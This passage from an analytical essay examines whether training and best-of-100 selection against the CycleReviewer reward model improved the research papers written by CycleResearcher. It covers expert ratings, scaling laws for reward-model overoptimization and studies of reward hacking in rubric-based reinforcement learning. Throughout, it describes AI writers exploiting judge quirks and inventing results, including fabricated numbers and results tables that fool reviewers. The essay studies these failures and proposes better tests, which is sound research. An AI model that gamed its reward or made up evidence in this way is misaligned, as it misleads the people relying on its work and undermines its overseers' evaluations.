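The highest-scoring draft tends to be both better than average and overrated by CycleReviewer. Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus an independent error. The expected gain in quality from selection is then the gain in score multiplied by the share of the score variance that comes from quality. The selected papers would be 0.83 points better than an average draft if that share is half, but only 0.17 points better if it is a tenth. CycleReviewer's accuracy on human papers doesn't establish what the share is for drafts by one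 Writer.

It is also unclear whether the hundred drafts came from a single reference list. If they came from many, selection would favor topics that CycleReviewer scores generously, as well as better papers.

A small piece of direct evidence on what the top-scoring drafts contain comes from another system. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve on the method, runs the experiments and writes up the results. It produced six papers for each of three starting papers. For each set, one of the researchers, who knew the starting paper well, read the generated papers, results and code and picked the best one.

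For one of the three starting papers, DeepReviewer gave the chosen paper a 6 but gave others in the set 6.25 and 6.50. The team read these higher-scoring papers and found more made-up numbers and unsupported claims than in the chosen one. Selecting by score alone would have kept one of the worse papers. A handful of papers is too few to show how often this happens, but it is the failure one would expect from a reviewer model that can't check results.

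### What three experts thought

The human study used papers that had been through this selection. Weng and colleagues recruited three natural language processing researchers who had reviewed for leading conferences in the field. Each rated 20 papers over a week, ten by CycleResearcher-12B (each the best of 100) and ten by AI Scientist. AI Scientist had started from 50 ideas and refined its work three times. The team matched papers to each expert's interests, removed author information, and converted everything to plain formatted text. The experts followed the ICLR 2024 guidelines, with extra instructions to look for flaws in the experiments.

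| Papers | Overall | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024, accepted | 6.4 | not given | not given | not given |
| ICLR 2024, all submissions | 5.5 | not given | not given | not given |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| AI Scientist | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The lead over AI Scientist is the most reliable result here because the same three people rated both sets of papers, so a strict expert would have lowered both averages. With 30 reviews per average and a noise variance of 1.76 for a single review, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.34, so a lead of 1.2 is unlikely to be chance. Variation between papers adds some uncertainty, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

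The cause of the lead is much harder to determine, because CycleResearcher had five advantages that AI Scientist lacked, and the study can't separate their effects. CycleResearcher had imitation training, reinforcement learning, a reference list compiled by a human author, selection from 100 drafts, and the freedom to invent its results.

The comparison with ICLR papers is looser. The conference's own reviewers rated those papers in 2024, and the study's three experts rated no human papers. The gap of 0.7 points to the average submission is therefore too large if the experts were stricter than the conference reviewers, and too small if they were more lenient. Three people are too few for such differences to average out. Still, the experts would have to be fairly strict to explain the whole gap of 1.6 points to accepted papers, and Weng and colleagues conclude that CycleResearcher falls short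 of both groups.

CycleReviewer had ranked the papers quite differently from the experts. The selected papers probably averaged about 7.0 with CycleReviewer, 1.3 points above accepted papers, but the experts gave them 4.8. The experts may simply have been stricter, which could explain part of this 2.2-point difference. CycleReviewer gave AI Scientist's papers 4.31 and the experts gave them 3.6, so the experts were roughly 0.7 points stricter on those papers. If that was true in general, about 1.5 points remain unexplained, which is close to the 1.66 points that selection had added.

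CycleReviewer rated CycleResearcher's *unselected* papers 1.05 points above AI Scientist's, and the experts rated the *selected* ones 1.2 points above. If the experts would have given the unselected papers the same 1.05-point lead, then picking the best of 100 raised the experts' ratings by only 0.15 points. This estimate is fragile, because review noise alone gives it a range from about −0.5 to 0.8, and the two evaluations may not have used the same AI Scientist papers. But it is a good reason to want human ratings of unselected papers, and there are none.

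The study also has no papers that the Writer produced before reinforcement learning. Goel and colleagues' experts compared research plans from before and after training, but no one has done this for CycleResearcher's papers. The human ratings therefore can't show whether training on reviewer scores improved the papers.

Weng and colleagues don't mention telling these experts that the results were invented. The experts were independent of CycleReviewer but worked from the same text, so their soundness scores, like CycleReviewer's, can't show whether results are real or invented.

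### Later evaluations

Three later studies compared CycleResearcher with other systems. None included the version of the Writer from before reinforcement learning, but they give some idea of how CycleResearcher's papers fare outside the original team's tests.

Miyai and colleagues had DeepReviewer score publicly available papers from several systems. Several of DeepReviewer's creators also worked on CycleReviewer, but DeepReviewer starts from a different base model, Phi-4. It gave six papers by CycleResearcher-12B an average of 3.92 out of 10, with individual scores from 3 to 5. Ten papers by AI Scientist averaged 3.30.

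CycleResearcher still leads AI Scientist in DeepReviewer's scores, but by 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 in CycleReviewer's. With so few papers, the smaller lead is within about two standard errors of zero. The six papers may also be better than CycleResearcher's typical output, since Miyai and colleagues note that developers often choose which papers to publish. Most of CycleResearcher's drop from 5.36 to 3.92 is probably due to DeepReviewer's harsher scoring, because AI Scientist's average also fell by a full point.

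The other human evaluation is in *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026). *MLReplicate* took eight papers that had won awards at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and asked six systems to write a paper on each topic. CycleResearcher-12B received the topic and the original reference list. An automated review process, which used DeepReviewer and two other reviewer models, accepted 10 of the 37 papers it assessed. At most three of those ten were CycleResearcher's. Human experts reviewed only the accepted papers, with three reviews for each, and knew that an AI system had written them.

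The experts' average ratings fell between reject and borderline reject for every system. CycleResearcher did slightly better than the others, with two borderline accepts from individual reviewers. Complaints about its papers included contradictory claims about speed, duplicate tables and references to content that didn't exist. The contradictions resemble those in the published grokking example.

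The experts reported made-up or unsupported claims in 33% of their reviews of CycleResearcher's papers, compared with 59% for Agent Laboratory, 67% for Tiny Scientist and 100% for AI Researcher. CycleResearcher had the lowest rate even though it is the only one of the four that doesn't run experiments.

This finding comes from at most nine reviews, and two of the eight topics were position papers, which may not need measurements. Still, it suggests that experts who read only the paper have trouble recognizing invented results when the prose is fluent. The problem was easier to see in AI Researcher's papers, which had placeholders where the dataset names should have been. Human review of the text alone is therefore a weak check on a Writer that makes up its evidence.

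Gaddipati and colleagues also compared the experts' ratings with the automated ones. The correlation was 0.29 for the overall rating, but 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for contribution. They conclude from the low overall correlation that automated reviewers don't reliably capture human judgment of a whole paper. That may be right, but ten papers are too few to establish it, because a correlation of 0.29 in a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The experts also saw only papers that had passed the automated review, and excluding low-scoring papers usually weakens a correlation.

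In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) report the harshest scores. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rate papers from 1 to 5. CycleResearcher's 15 papers averaged 2.0 with GPT-5.4 and exactly 1 with each of the other two models. Both versions of AI Scientist scored about as low.

It isn't clear that this study tested the trained Writer. Its cost table lists GPT-4o as the language model for every system, including CycleResearcher, at $17 per paper, while Gaddipati and colleagues ran the 12B model for $0.46. Even if it did test the trained Writer, a reviewer that gives every paper the lowest possible score can't detect an improvement. Ravideshik and Kejriwal cite a correlation of 0.907 between Gemini and Claude as evidence that the panel is reliable. But the correlation is high mostly because both models gave a 1 to nearly all papers from the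 four systems under test and higher scores to most of the 15 papers from a fifth system, which served as the benchmark.

### A better test

The before-and-after comparison described earlier would show more if people and held-out reviewers (reviewer models that gave no rewards in training) also scored the papers. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers collect several hundred reference lists that played no part in training. The earlier and later versions of the Writer each produce one draft per list, with no selection. For some lists, the later version also produces 100 drafts, and CycleReviewer picks the best.
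2. A coding agent carries out the experiments that each draft proposes, with the same budget for every draft. The version of the Writer that planned the experiments then finishes the paper from the measured results. The researchers keep the original draft with its invented results as well.
3. Several held-out reviewers score all the papers. They should come from different model families and should have learned from different data, such as reviews from other years and conferences. Before using one, the researchers check that it gives different scores to human papers of different quality and that its scores don't pile up at one end of the scale.
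4. Human experts review the papers without knowing which version wrote them or whether the results are real. The researchers put all papers in the same format and mix in some human preprints and accepted papers, so that the same people rate everything. At the end, the experts guess where each paper came from, which shows whether the blinding worked.

The quantity of interest is the gain from training according to each reviewer, since average scores depend so much on how strict a reviewer is. Different patterns would point to different explanations:

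| Where the gain appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only with CycleReviewer | The Writer learned CycleReviewer's quirks |
| With held-out reviewer models but not with experts | The Writer learned what language models in general overrate |
| With experts, but only when the results are invented | The Writer learned to invent more attractive results |
| With experts when the results are measured | The Writer learned to plan or present research better |

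The last row still combines planning and presentation. Separating those would take edits to the papers' framing like the ones described earlier.

Step 2 is expensive but feasible. If other plans take about as much money and compute to carry out as the grokking example, a thousand papers would take about $20,000 and 6,000 GPU-hours. Some plans would fail, and the researchers should count those failures against the version that proposed them, because leaving them out would favor whichever version made the less realistic plans. Gaddipati and colleagues list the lack of a step like step 2 as a limitation of their benchmark.

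Blinded human review of AI-written papers has a small-scale precedent. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes sending papers by a newer version of AI Scientist through the official review process of an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organizers' agreement. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions.

In Miyai and colleagues' comparison, DeepReviewer gave that system's three public papers at most 3.25 each. If the workshop paper was among them, the model and the human reviewers were about three points apart. Workshops have a lower bar than the main conference, which could account for part of the gap. But skipping the human reviews in step 4 would be risky, even if the held-out models agreed with each other.

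### How many reviews it would take

The human part of the test would have to be large, because a gain of 0.24 points is small compared with the disagreement between reviewers. For two groups of equal size, the number of reviews needed in each is:

n = 2σ² (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

- σ² is the noise variance of a single review, 1.76 by the earlier estimate.
- δ is the gain to detect, 0.24 points.
- z₁ is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level.
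- z₂ is 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (the test's power).

n = 2 × 1.76 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.24² ≈ 480

The test therefore needs about 480 reviews of papers the Writer wrote before reinforcement learning and another 480 of papers it wrote afterward. By the same formula, Weng and colleagues' study, with 30 reviews per group, could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. A study of that size comparing the Writer before and after training would have about an 11% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.24.

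The figure of 480 also leaves out variation between papers. If papers from the same Writer differ in quality with a variance of 0.5, and each paper gets one review, each group needs about 620 papers. With two reviews per paper, each group would need only about 380 papers but about 750 reviews. Expert time costs far more than $20 per paper, so it would be cheaper to generate more papers and review each one once. If each review takes three hours, which is a guess, this would take about 3,700 hours in total, compared with 225 hours for Goel and colleagues' whole human study.

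Having the same expert review both papers from a reference list would help, because the expert's strictness would cancel out of the comparison. If strictness accounts for half of the noise variance, 240 experts reviewing two papers each would replace the 960 separate reviews, again ignoring variation between papers. An expert who reads two papers on the same topic may judge the second against the first, so the researchers would have to randomize the order.

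A larger gain would take far fewer reviews to detect, since the number needed falls with the square of the difference. If longer training raised the reviewer score by 0.72 points and experts saw the same gain, about 53 reviews per group would be enough. The effect of selection could be tested without any new training. If half of its 1.66-point gain is real, 40 reviews of selected papers and 40 of unselected ones would probably detect it, and would not cost much more than the study Weng and colleagues already ran.

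## Whether overoptimization results predict a decline in quality

CycleResearcher's papers have too few human ratings to show how their quality changed as the reviewer score rose. Researchers have studied this relationship in much more detail for shorter texts, such as chat answers, summaries and medical advice. They usually find that quality improves more slowly than the score, and often that it eventually drops.

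If the reviewer model's score rises by 1.5 points and quality by 0.3, the score exaggerates the improvement, but the papers are still getting better. Overoptimization begins only when raising the score further no longer improves quality, and it is much harder to predict than an exaggerated score.

### A large model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human ratings. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true quality of a text. They used those scores to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs of answers that a language model gave to a wide range of instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a writing model with 1.2 billion parameters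 against a small reward model, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized writer and the original one. This is the average, over the optimized writer's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the optimized writer to its probability under the original. It is zero if the writer hasn't changed. At 3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the optimized writer's outputs are typically about 20 times (e³) as likely as they were before.

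For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 100 drafts, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of the KL divergence, d, which is about 1.9 in this case. They found that the gain in gold score, R, follows a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

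Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Quality declines more slowly with reinforcement learning, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it still held. The best of 100 is well inside that range, although their data came from chat answers.

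Larger reward models were harder to exploit, with a smaller β for both methods. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The result matters for CycleReviewer, which was trained with 12 passes over 4,189 papers. The extra passes may have taught it to imitate the reviews of those papers more closely, but they gave it no new opinions to learn from.

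A 6-billion-parameter writer gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Training directly on preference pairs

CycleResearcher was trained with SimPO, one of a family of methods, including DPO, that train a writer directly on preferred and rejected outputs. Gao and colleagues didn't test these methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three of them (DPO, IPO and SLiC). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings for how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

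Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. With the looser settings, the win rate was often highest after a quarter of a pass over the data, then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model did worst, and the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but do not favor either formula. The usual training statistics did not predict the fall. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy on preference pairs were at most weakly related to the win rate.

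SimPO wasn't part of the study. It probably behaves more like DPO than like IPO, because IPO penalizes the preferred output's lead over the rejected one when it grows too large, while SimPO's loss keeps shrinking as the lead grows. SimPO also has no reference model to keep the writer near its starting point, although the likelihood term that Weng and colleagues added may partly make up for this.

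The quality of CycleResearcher's papers could decline for two reasons. The preference method could damage the Writer even if every pair were labelled correctly, or the Writer could learn CycleReviewer's mistakes. Some of the damage from the method would lower the reviewer score. Without the likelihood term, for example, the average score fell below that of the model trained only by imitation. The score rose under the full procedure, so this damage apparently didn't outweigh the gains. But the rise can't rule out learned mistakes, since they would also raise the score.

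### How much the labels can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and, for each model, looked for the n up to 8,192 at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold score.

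The peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the main experiment and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root comes as much from the theory as from the fit. Under either formula, the gains from extra data shrink quickly.

The theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, among which a writer chooses using noisy comparisons. Let K be the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the standard deviation of quality. The average gain in quality is then at most:

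σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit comes from how far the writer has moved, and the second from how much can be learned from the data. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with ln(pM), since a larger K adds risk but little potential gain.

A rough estimate for CycleReviewer can treat each of its 4,189 training papers as one comparison. If all of them were relevant to the draft, ln(pM) would be about 8.3 nats, far more than the 3.6 nats of best-of-100 selection. But most computer vision papers provide little information about which of two drafts on language models is better. If only about 37 of the training papers were relevant to a given reference list, ln(pM) would be 3.6. The amount of review data could therefore limit how far selection can safely go, but it isn't clear that it does.

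### Fitting the curve to the best of 100

In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, n alone determines d, so the gain in quality from selecting the best of 100 CycleResearcher papers should be 1.9α − 3.6β. But neither coefficient is known. The only human measurement is the experts' average of 4.8 for the selected papers, which doesn't show a gain because no one rated unselected papers for comparison.

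To see how little one measurement settles, suppose the experts would have found a gain of 0.15 points, the fragile estimate from the previous section. Very different curves pass through that point:

| | α | β | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise | 0.10 | 0.011 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| Early peak | 0.50 | 0.221 | +0.28 | +0.15 | −0.09 |

If the slow rise is correct, selecting from more drafts would still improve the papers. If the early peak is correct, quality was highest with the best of about 9 drafts, and selecting the best of 1,000 would give worse papers than not selecting at all.

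Coefficients from other experiments can't settle the matter, because they depend on the reward model, its training data and the task. Human ratings of unselected papers and of papers selected at two different values of n would be enough to solve for α and β. Ratings at a third value would also test whether the formula applies to papers. The ratings would all have to be quite precise, because the two curves in the table are never more than about 0.3 points apart.

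### A simpler model of selection

Without enough data for the curve, one can still use the simpler estimate from the previous section. If quality accounts for half of the variance in drafts' scores, about 0.83 of the 1.66 points gained by selection are a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues derive the same rule for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed.

For n between 10 and 1,000, the best of n draws lies about 1.3d standard deviations above the mean, so this model is nearly the same as Gao and colleagues' formula with β set to zero and α equal to 0.87 times the share of the variance that comes from quality. With β at zero, selecting from more drafts always raises quality, though the gain is smaller when that share is smaller.

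Quality did decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so errors of this kind can't have been the whole explanation. They attribute most of the decline to outputs becoming less like the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping.

The figure of one half is also an assumption, and CycleReviewer's measured accuracy doesn't give a better one. On human papers, the variance of its error is between 0.65 and 0.85. The variance of the drafts' scores is only 0.44 (0.66²), which is less than the error alone would contribute if errors on drafts were independent and just as large. One explanation is that CycleReviewer misjudges drafts by the same Writer in similar ways, so much of the error cancels when their scores are compared. It may also score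 good and bad drafts too close together.

In that second case, the model could be too pessimistic. If drafts that score 7 were worth a 7 on average, the whole 1.66-point gain would be real, however large the errors on individual drafts. Fitting a model to human ratings tends to make its scores right on average in this way for human papers. But the experts' average of 4.8 makes this hard to believe for the selected drafts, even if those experts were fairly strict.

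### Rare but very large errors

The model's predictions could also be far too optimistic, because it assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how much this assumption matters. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution is light-tailed because its probabilities fall faster than an exponential.

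Suppose one keeps only texts whose score exceeds some threshold, and then raises the threshold. If error and quality are independent, the outcome depends on the tails:

- If the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the remaining texts rises without limit.
- If the error has heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of quality, the average quality of the remaining texts returns to what it was before any selection.

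When errors are light-tailed, a text with an extremely high score usually has both high quality and a favorable error. When they are heavy-tailed, such a score is more likely to come from a very large error than from unusual quality, so it is almost no evidence of quality. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar result for training with a KL penalty, a common safeguard.

CycleReviewer's scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because they stop at 10. But selection from 100 drafts doesn't need infinite errors to go wrong. Suppose that quality varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and that CycleReviewer judges 98% of them perfectly. The other 2% contain something that fools it, perhaps an especially impressive invented results table, and they get an extra 1.68 points. This bonus reproduces the observed gain for the best of 100. The table compares the result with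 the normal model in which half of the variance is error:

| | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors: gain in score | 1.02 | 1.66 | 2.14 |
| Normal errors: gain in quality | 0.51 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Rare large errors: gain in score | 0.65 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| Rare large errors: gain in quality | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

With rare large errors, only 0.24 of the 1.66 points are real, although quality accounts for about 62% of the variance in scores. Among 100 drafts, there is an 87% chance that at least one is greatly overrated by CycleReviewer, and that draft almost always gets selected. The top-scoring draft of 100 is therefore worse than the top-scoring draft of 10. Quality improves again at 1,000 because about 20 drafts are overrated, and selection picks a good one among them. If the errors were truly heavy-tailed, quality would not recover, because some drafts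 would always have even larger errors.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for chat and found little sign of them. One of these, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. An adversarial search for high-scoring text found none with an extreme reward. The best text it found scored about 1.9 points above average, and was so improbable that a model would need a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model to produce it just 1% of the time.

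Those results are reassuring for chat, as is Aouad and colleagues' success with a normal model. But a paper has many more places for a persuasive mistake than a chat answer does, and no one has published such a test for a reviewer model that reads whole papers. Researchers could run one with fairly little effort by scoring a few thousand drafts, checking whether the highest scores are more extreme than a normal distribution would produce, and reading those drafts to see why.

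### Training against a language-model judge

Most experiments so far have used reward models that output a single number. Two studies from 2026 used language models that read and grade text, which is closer to what CycleReviewer does.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge model decided which criteria in each question's rubric the answer met. Every 25 training steps, a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers, but its grades were not used in training. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%.

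With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The team also measured what share of newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The gap was already there at the first measurement, long before quality stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score peaked at step 250 of 475. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but was still well above its starting level. The model trained with the strong judge kept its gains to the end.

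However, those results all come from grading against rubrics. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same panel to compare medical answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge for 78.4% of questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model for 85.8%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding.

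Whether quality had declined therefore depended on the reference judgment, the separate assessment used to check the training score. This makes the scores that a second reviewer model gave CycleResearcher's papers even less reassuring, since that model had learned from the same conference's reviews. Mahmoud and colleagues found reasonable agreement between the panel's grading and that of human experts, but only tested this on answers from other models. They also ran each training setup only once.

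Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in the judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, one copy of a judge model scores an answer normally and another checks it for a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The reward is the normal score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. Because they knew both parts of the reward, they could see exactly when the writer, a 4-billion-parameter model, began to add the feature instead of improving its answers.

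They tested four features on two tasks. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step when two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the reward and the normal score, and how common the feature was among high-scoring answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
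| Following instructions | Output format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Following instructions | Blessings | none | – | – |
| Medical advice | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical advice | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Medical advice | Output format | none | – | – |

(The benchmark is IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. The untrained model scored 31.7 and 42.8 on them, and a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3 and 47.4.)

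All six models that exploited the bonus did worse than the model trained without it. Four of them also did worse than the untrained model. The other two, both medical models, did slightly better than the untrained model, but exploitation removed most of the benefit of training.

The odds ratio helps explain the differences in timing. It compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful ones. Within each task, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature that accompanies good answers, so the feature becomes more common and the writer has more chances to earn the bonus. This is plausible, but the pattern comes from only six runs.

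If this holds for papers, the features to worry about are those that good papers tend to have, such as ablation tables, strong comparisons and confident claims. A strange phrase that happens to raise CycleReviewer's scores would matter less, because the Writer would rarely produce it. Early exploitation would also be hard to notice, because the papers would seem to look more like good research.

### Does this carry over to paper writing?

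The best reason to doubt that preference training lowered the quality of CycleResearcher's papers is that it raised the reviewer score by only 0.24 points. Scores have a spread of 0.66 points between drafts, so keeping the higher-scoring of two drafts would raise the score by about 0.37. Gao and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection reach the same reward, their gold scores are fairly similar. By that comparison, preference training optimized less against CycleReviewer than choosing between two drafts would.

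The training settings support this. Each round probably had fewer than a hundred updates, and the learning rate was about an eighth of the one Mahmoud and colleagues used. In the CHERRL runs where exploitation occurred, it began between steps 68 and 478. But step counts aren't really comparable across methods, and the number of rounds is unknown.

Random mistakes in the preference pairs probably have little effect on this. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noise that reversed about a third of the preference labels, and the peak still grew with the amount of data in much the same way.

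There are also reasons to expect quality to decline earlier with papers than with chat. The most important is that Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues trained their reward models on answers from the same writer they later optimized or selected from. Their reward models were therefore most accurate when optimization began, and the early rise in quality depends on that accuracy. CycleReviewer was trained on human papers, so a draft with invented results is unlike its training data even before the writer is trained or its drafts are selected. The earlier experiments therefore don't guarantee that quality will rise at first under these conditions.

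Selection then moves the drafts further from CycleReviewer's training data. Most scores in that data lie between 4 and 7, so it contains relatively few examples in the range of the selected drafts, which score 7.02.

The length of a paper makes it hard to say how far the Writer has moved from its starting point. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so 3.6 nats over a 28,000-token paper is only 0.00013 nats per token. Even gentle training could exceed that and take the Writer beyond the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues tested for best-of-n. But much of the movement might be unrelated to the reward, such as a shift towards one of two equally good phrasings. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, and comparing papers with chat answers seems even less safe. They also say that their reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting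 point, so it may not describe a short preference stage even if the KL divergence is small.

Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, covering a distance d in k rounds of training raises the final gold score by βd ln k, but only if each round uses new human labels and a new reward model. Weng and colleagues sampled new drafts but kept the same CycleReviewer, so their repeated rounds don't offer the same protection, and the Writer could go on learning the same mistakes.

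The published amount of preference training seems unlikely to have done much harm, although there is some doubt because CycleReviewer was already judging unfamiliar text. Selecting the best of 100 is a more serious concern because it raised the score far more. A larger gain from training would need longer training, which would raise the same concern if it used the same frozen reviewer model.

### Predicting a gap and predicting a fall

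Predicting that the reviewer score will exaggerate the gain from selection requires very few assumptions. If CycleReviewer's errors are independent of quality, the highest-scoring drafts will be overrated on average, whatever the distribution of those errors. The main exception is a reviewer model whose high scores are accurate on average even among the selected drafts. Experts rated the selected papers lower than CycleReviewer did, which fits the prediction, although the experts being stricter could explain part of the difference.

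Predicting that quality will fall requires knowing what errors the reviewer model makes on the highest-scoring drafts, which have the fewest human ratings. A small change in what we assume about those errors can reverse the prediction. In the example with rare errors, the best of 100 drafts was worse than the best of 10, while with normal errors it was clearly better, even though the best of 100 had the same reviewer score in both cases.

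The timing of a decline is even harder to predict. Wang and colleagues used the same writer, judge and bonus throughout, yet exploitation began as early as step 68 in one run and never began in two others. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until about the end of training, even after the panel's score had peaked. They did find a useful signal in the similarity between the model's ordinary answers and those it gave when it could see the rubric. This similarity peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. But it detects a peak as it happens rather than forecasting one, and it needs a written rubric for each prompt, which CycleResearcher's training didn't have.

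## Safeguards used during training

Nobody can predict when a Writer's papers will start to get worse, so developers have looked for ways to limit how much training can exploit the reviewer model. The table lists the safeguards used in three of the systems. "Absent" means that the description of the training method doesn't mention the safeguard.

| Safeguard | CycleResearcher | Scientific Thinker | Goel and colleagues' plan writer |
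|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | absent | used | tested, then switched off |
| Likelihood term | used | absent | absent |
| Several reviewer models in the reward | proposed | absent | absent |
| Reviewer model updated during training | proposed | absent | absent |
| Length limit | absent | absent | used |
| Held-out reviewer | used after training | used after training | used during and after training |
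| Human review | used after training | absent | used after training |
| Reward from executed experiments | absent | absent | absent |

CycleResearcher is the only one of the three that writes whole papers, and the likelihood term was its only safeguard during training. The second reviewer model and the human experts came in afterwards, when they could no longer change what the Writer learned. (Weng and colleagues also provide a detector for machine-written text, watermarks and a restrictive licence, but these deal with misuse of the finished models.)

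### The KL penalty

A KL penalty charges the Writer for moving away from the model it started as. Training then maximizes:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reviewer score of draft y for prompt x, π is the Writer in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. β is the price of one nat of movement, in score points. The distribution that maximizes this objective is:

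π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so it cancels when we compare two drafts. The odds of one over the other are the original odds multiplied by exp(score difference/β). If one draft scores a point higher, its odds grow by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 2.7 at β = 1.

The formula also shows how much the average score can rise at a given β. If drafts' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.66, as best-of-n selection suggested for CycleResearcher, the average can rise by 0.66²/β, which is 0.44 points at β = 1 and 0.87 at β = 0.5. Matching the 1.66-point gain from picking the best of 100 drafts would require a β of about 0.26.

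The penalty limits how far the Writer moves but doesn't affect the direction. At β = 0.5, an extra point multiplies a draft's relative probability by 7.4, whether the point came from a better experiment or an invented results table.

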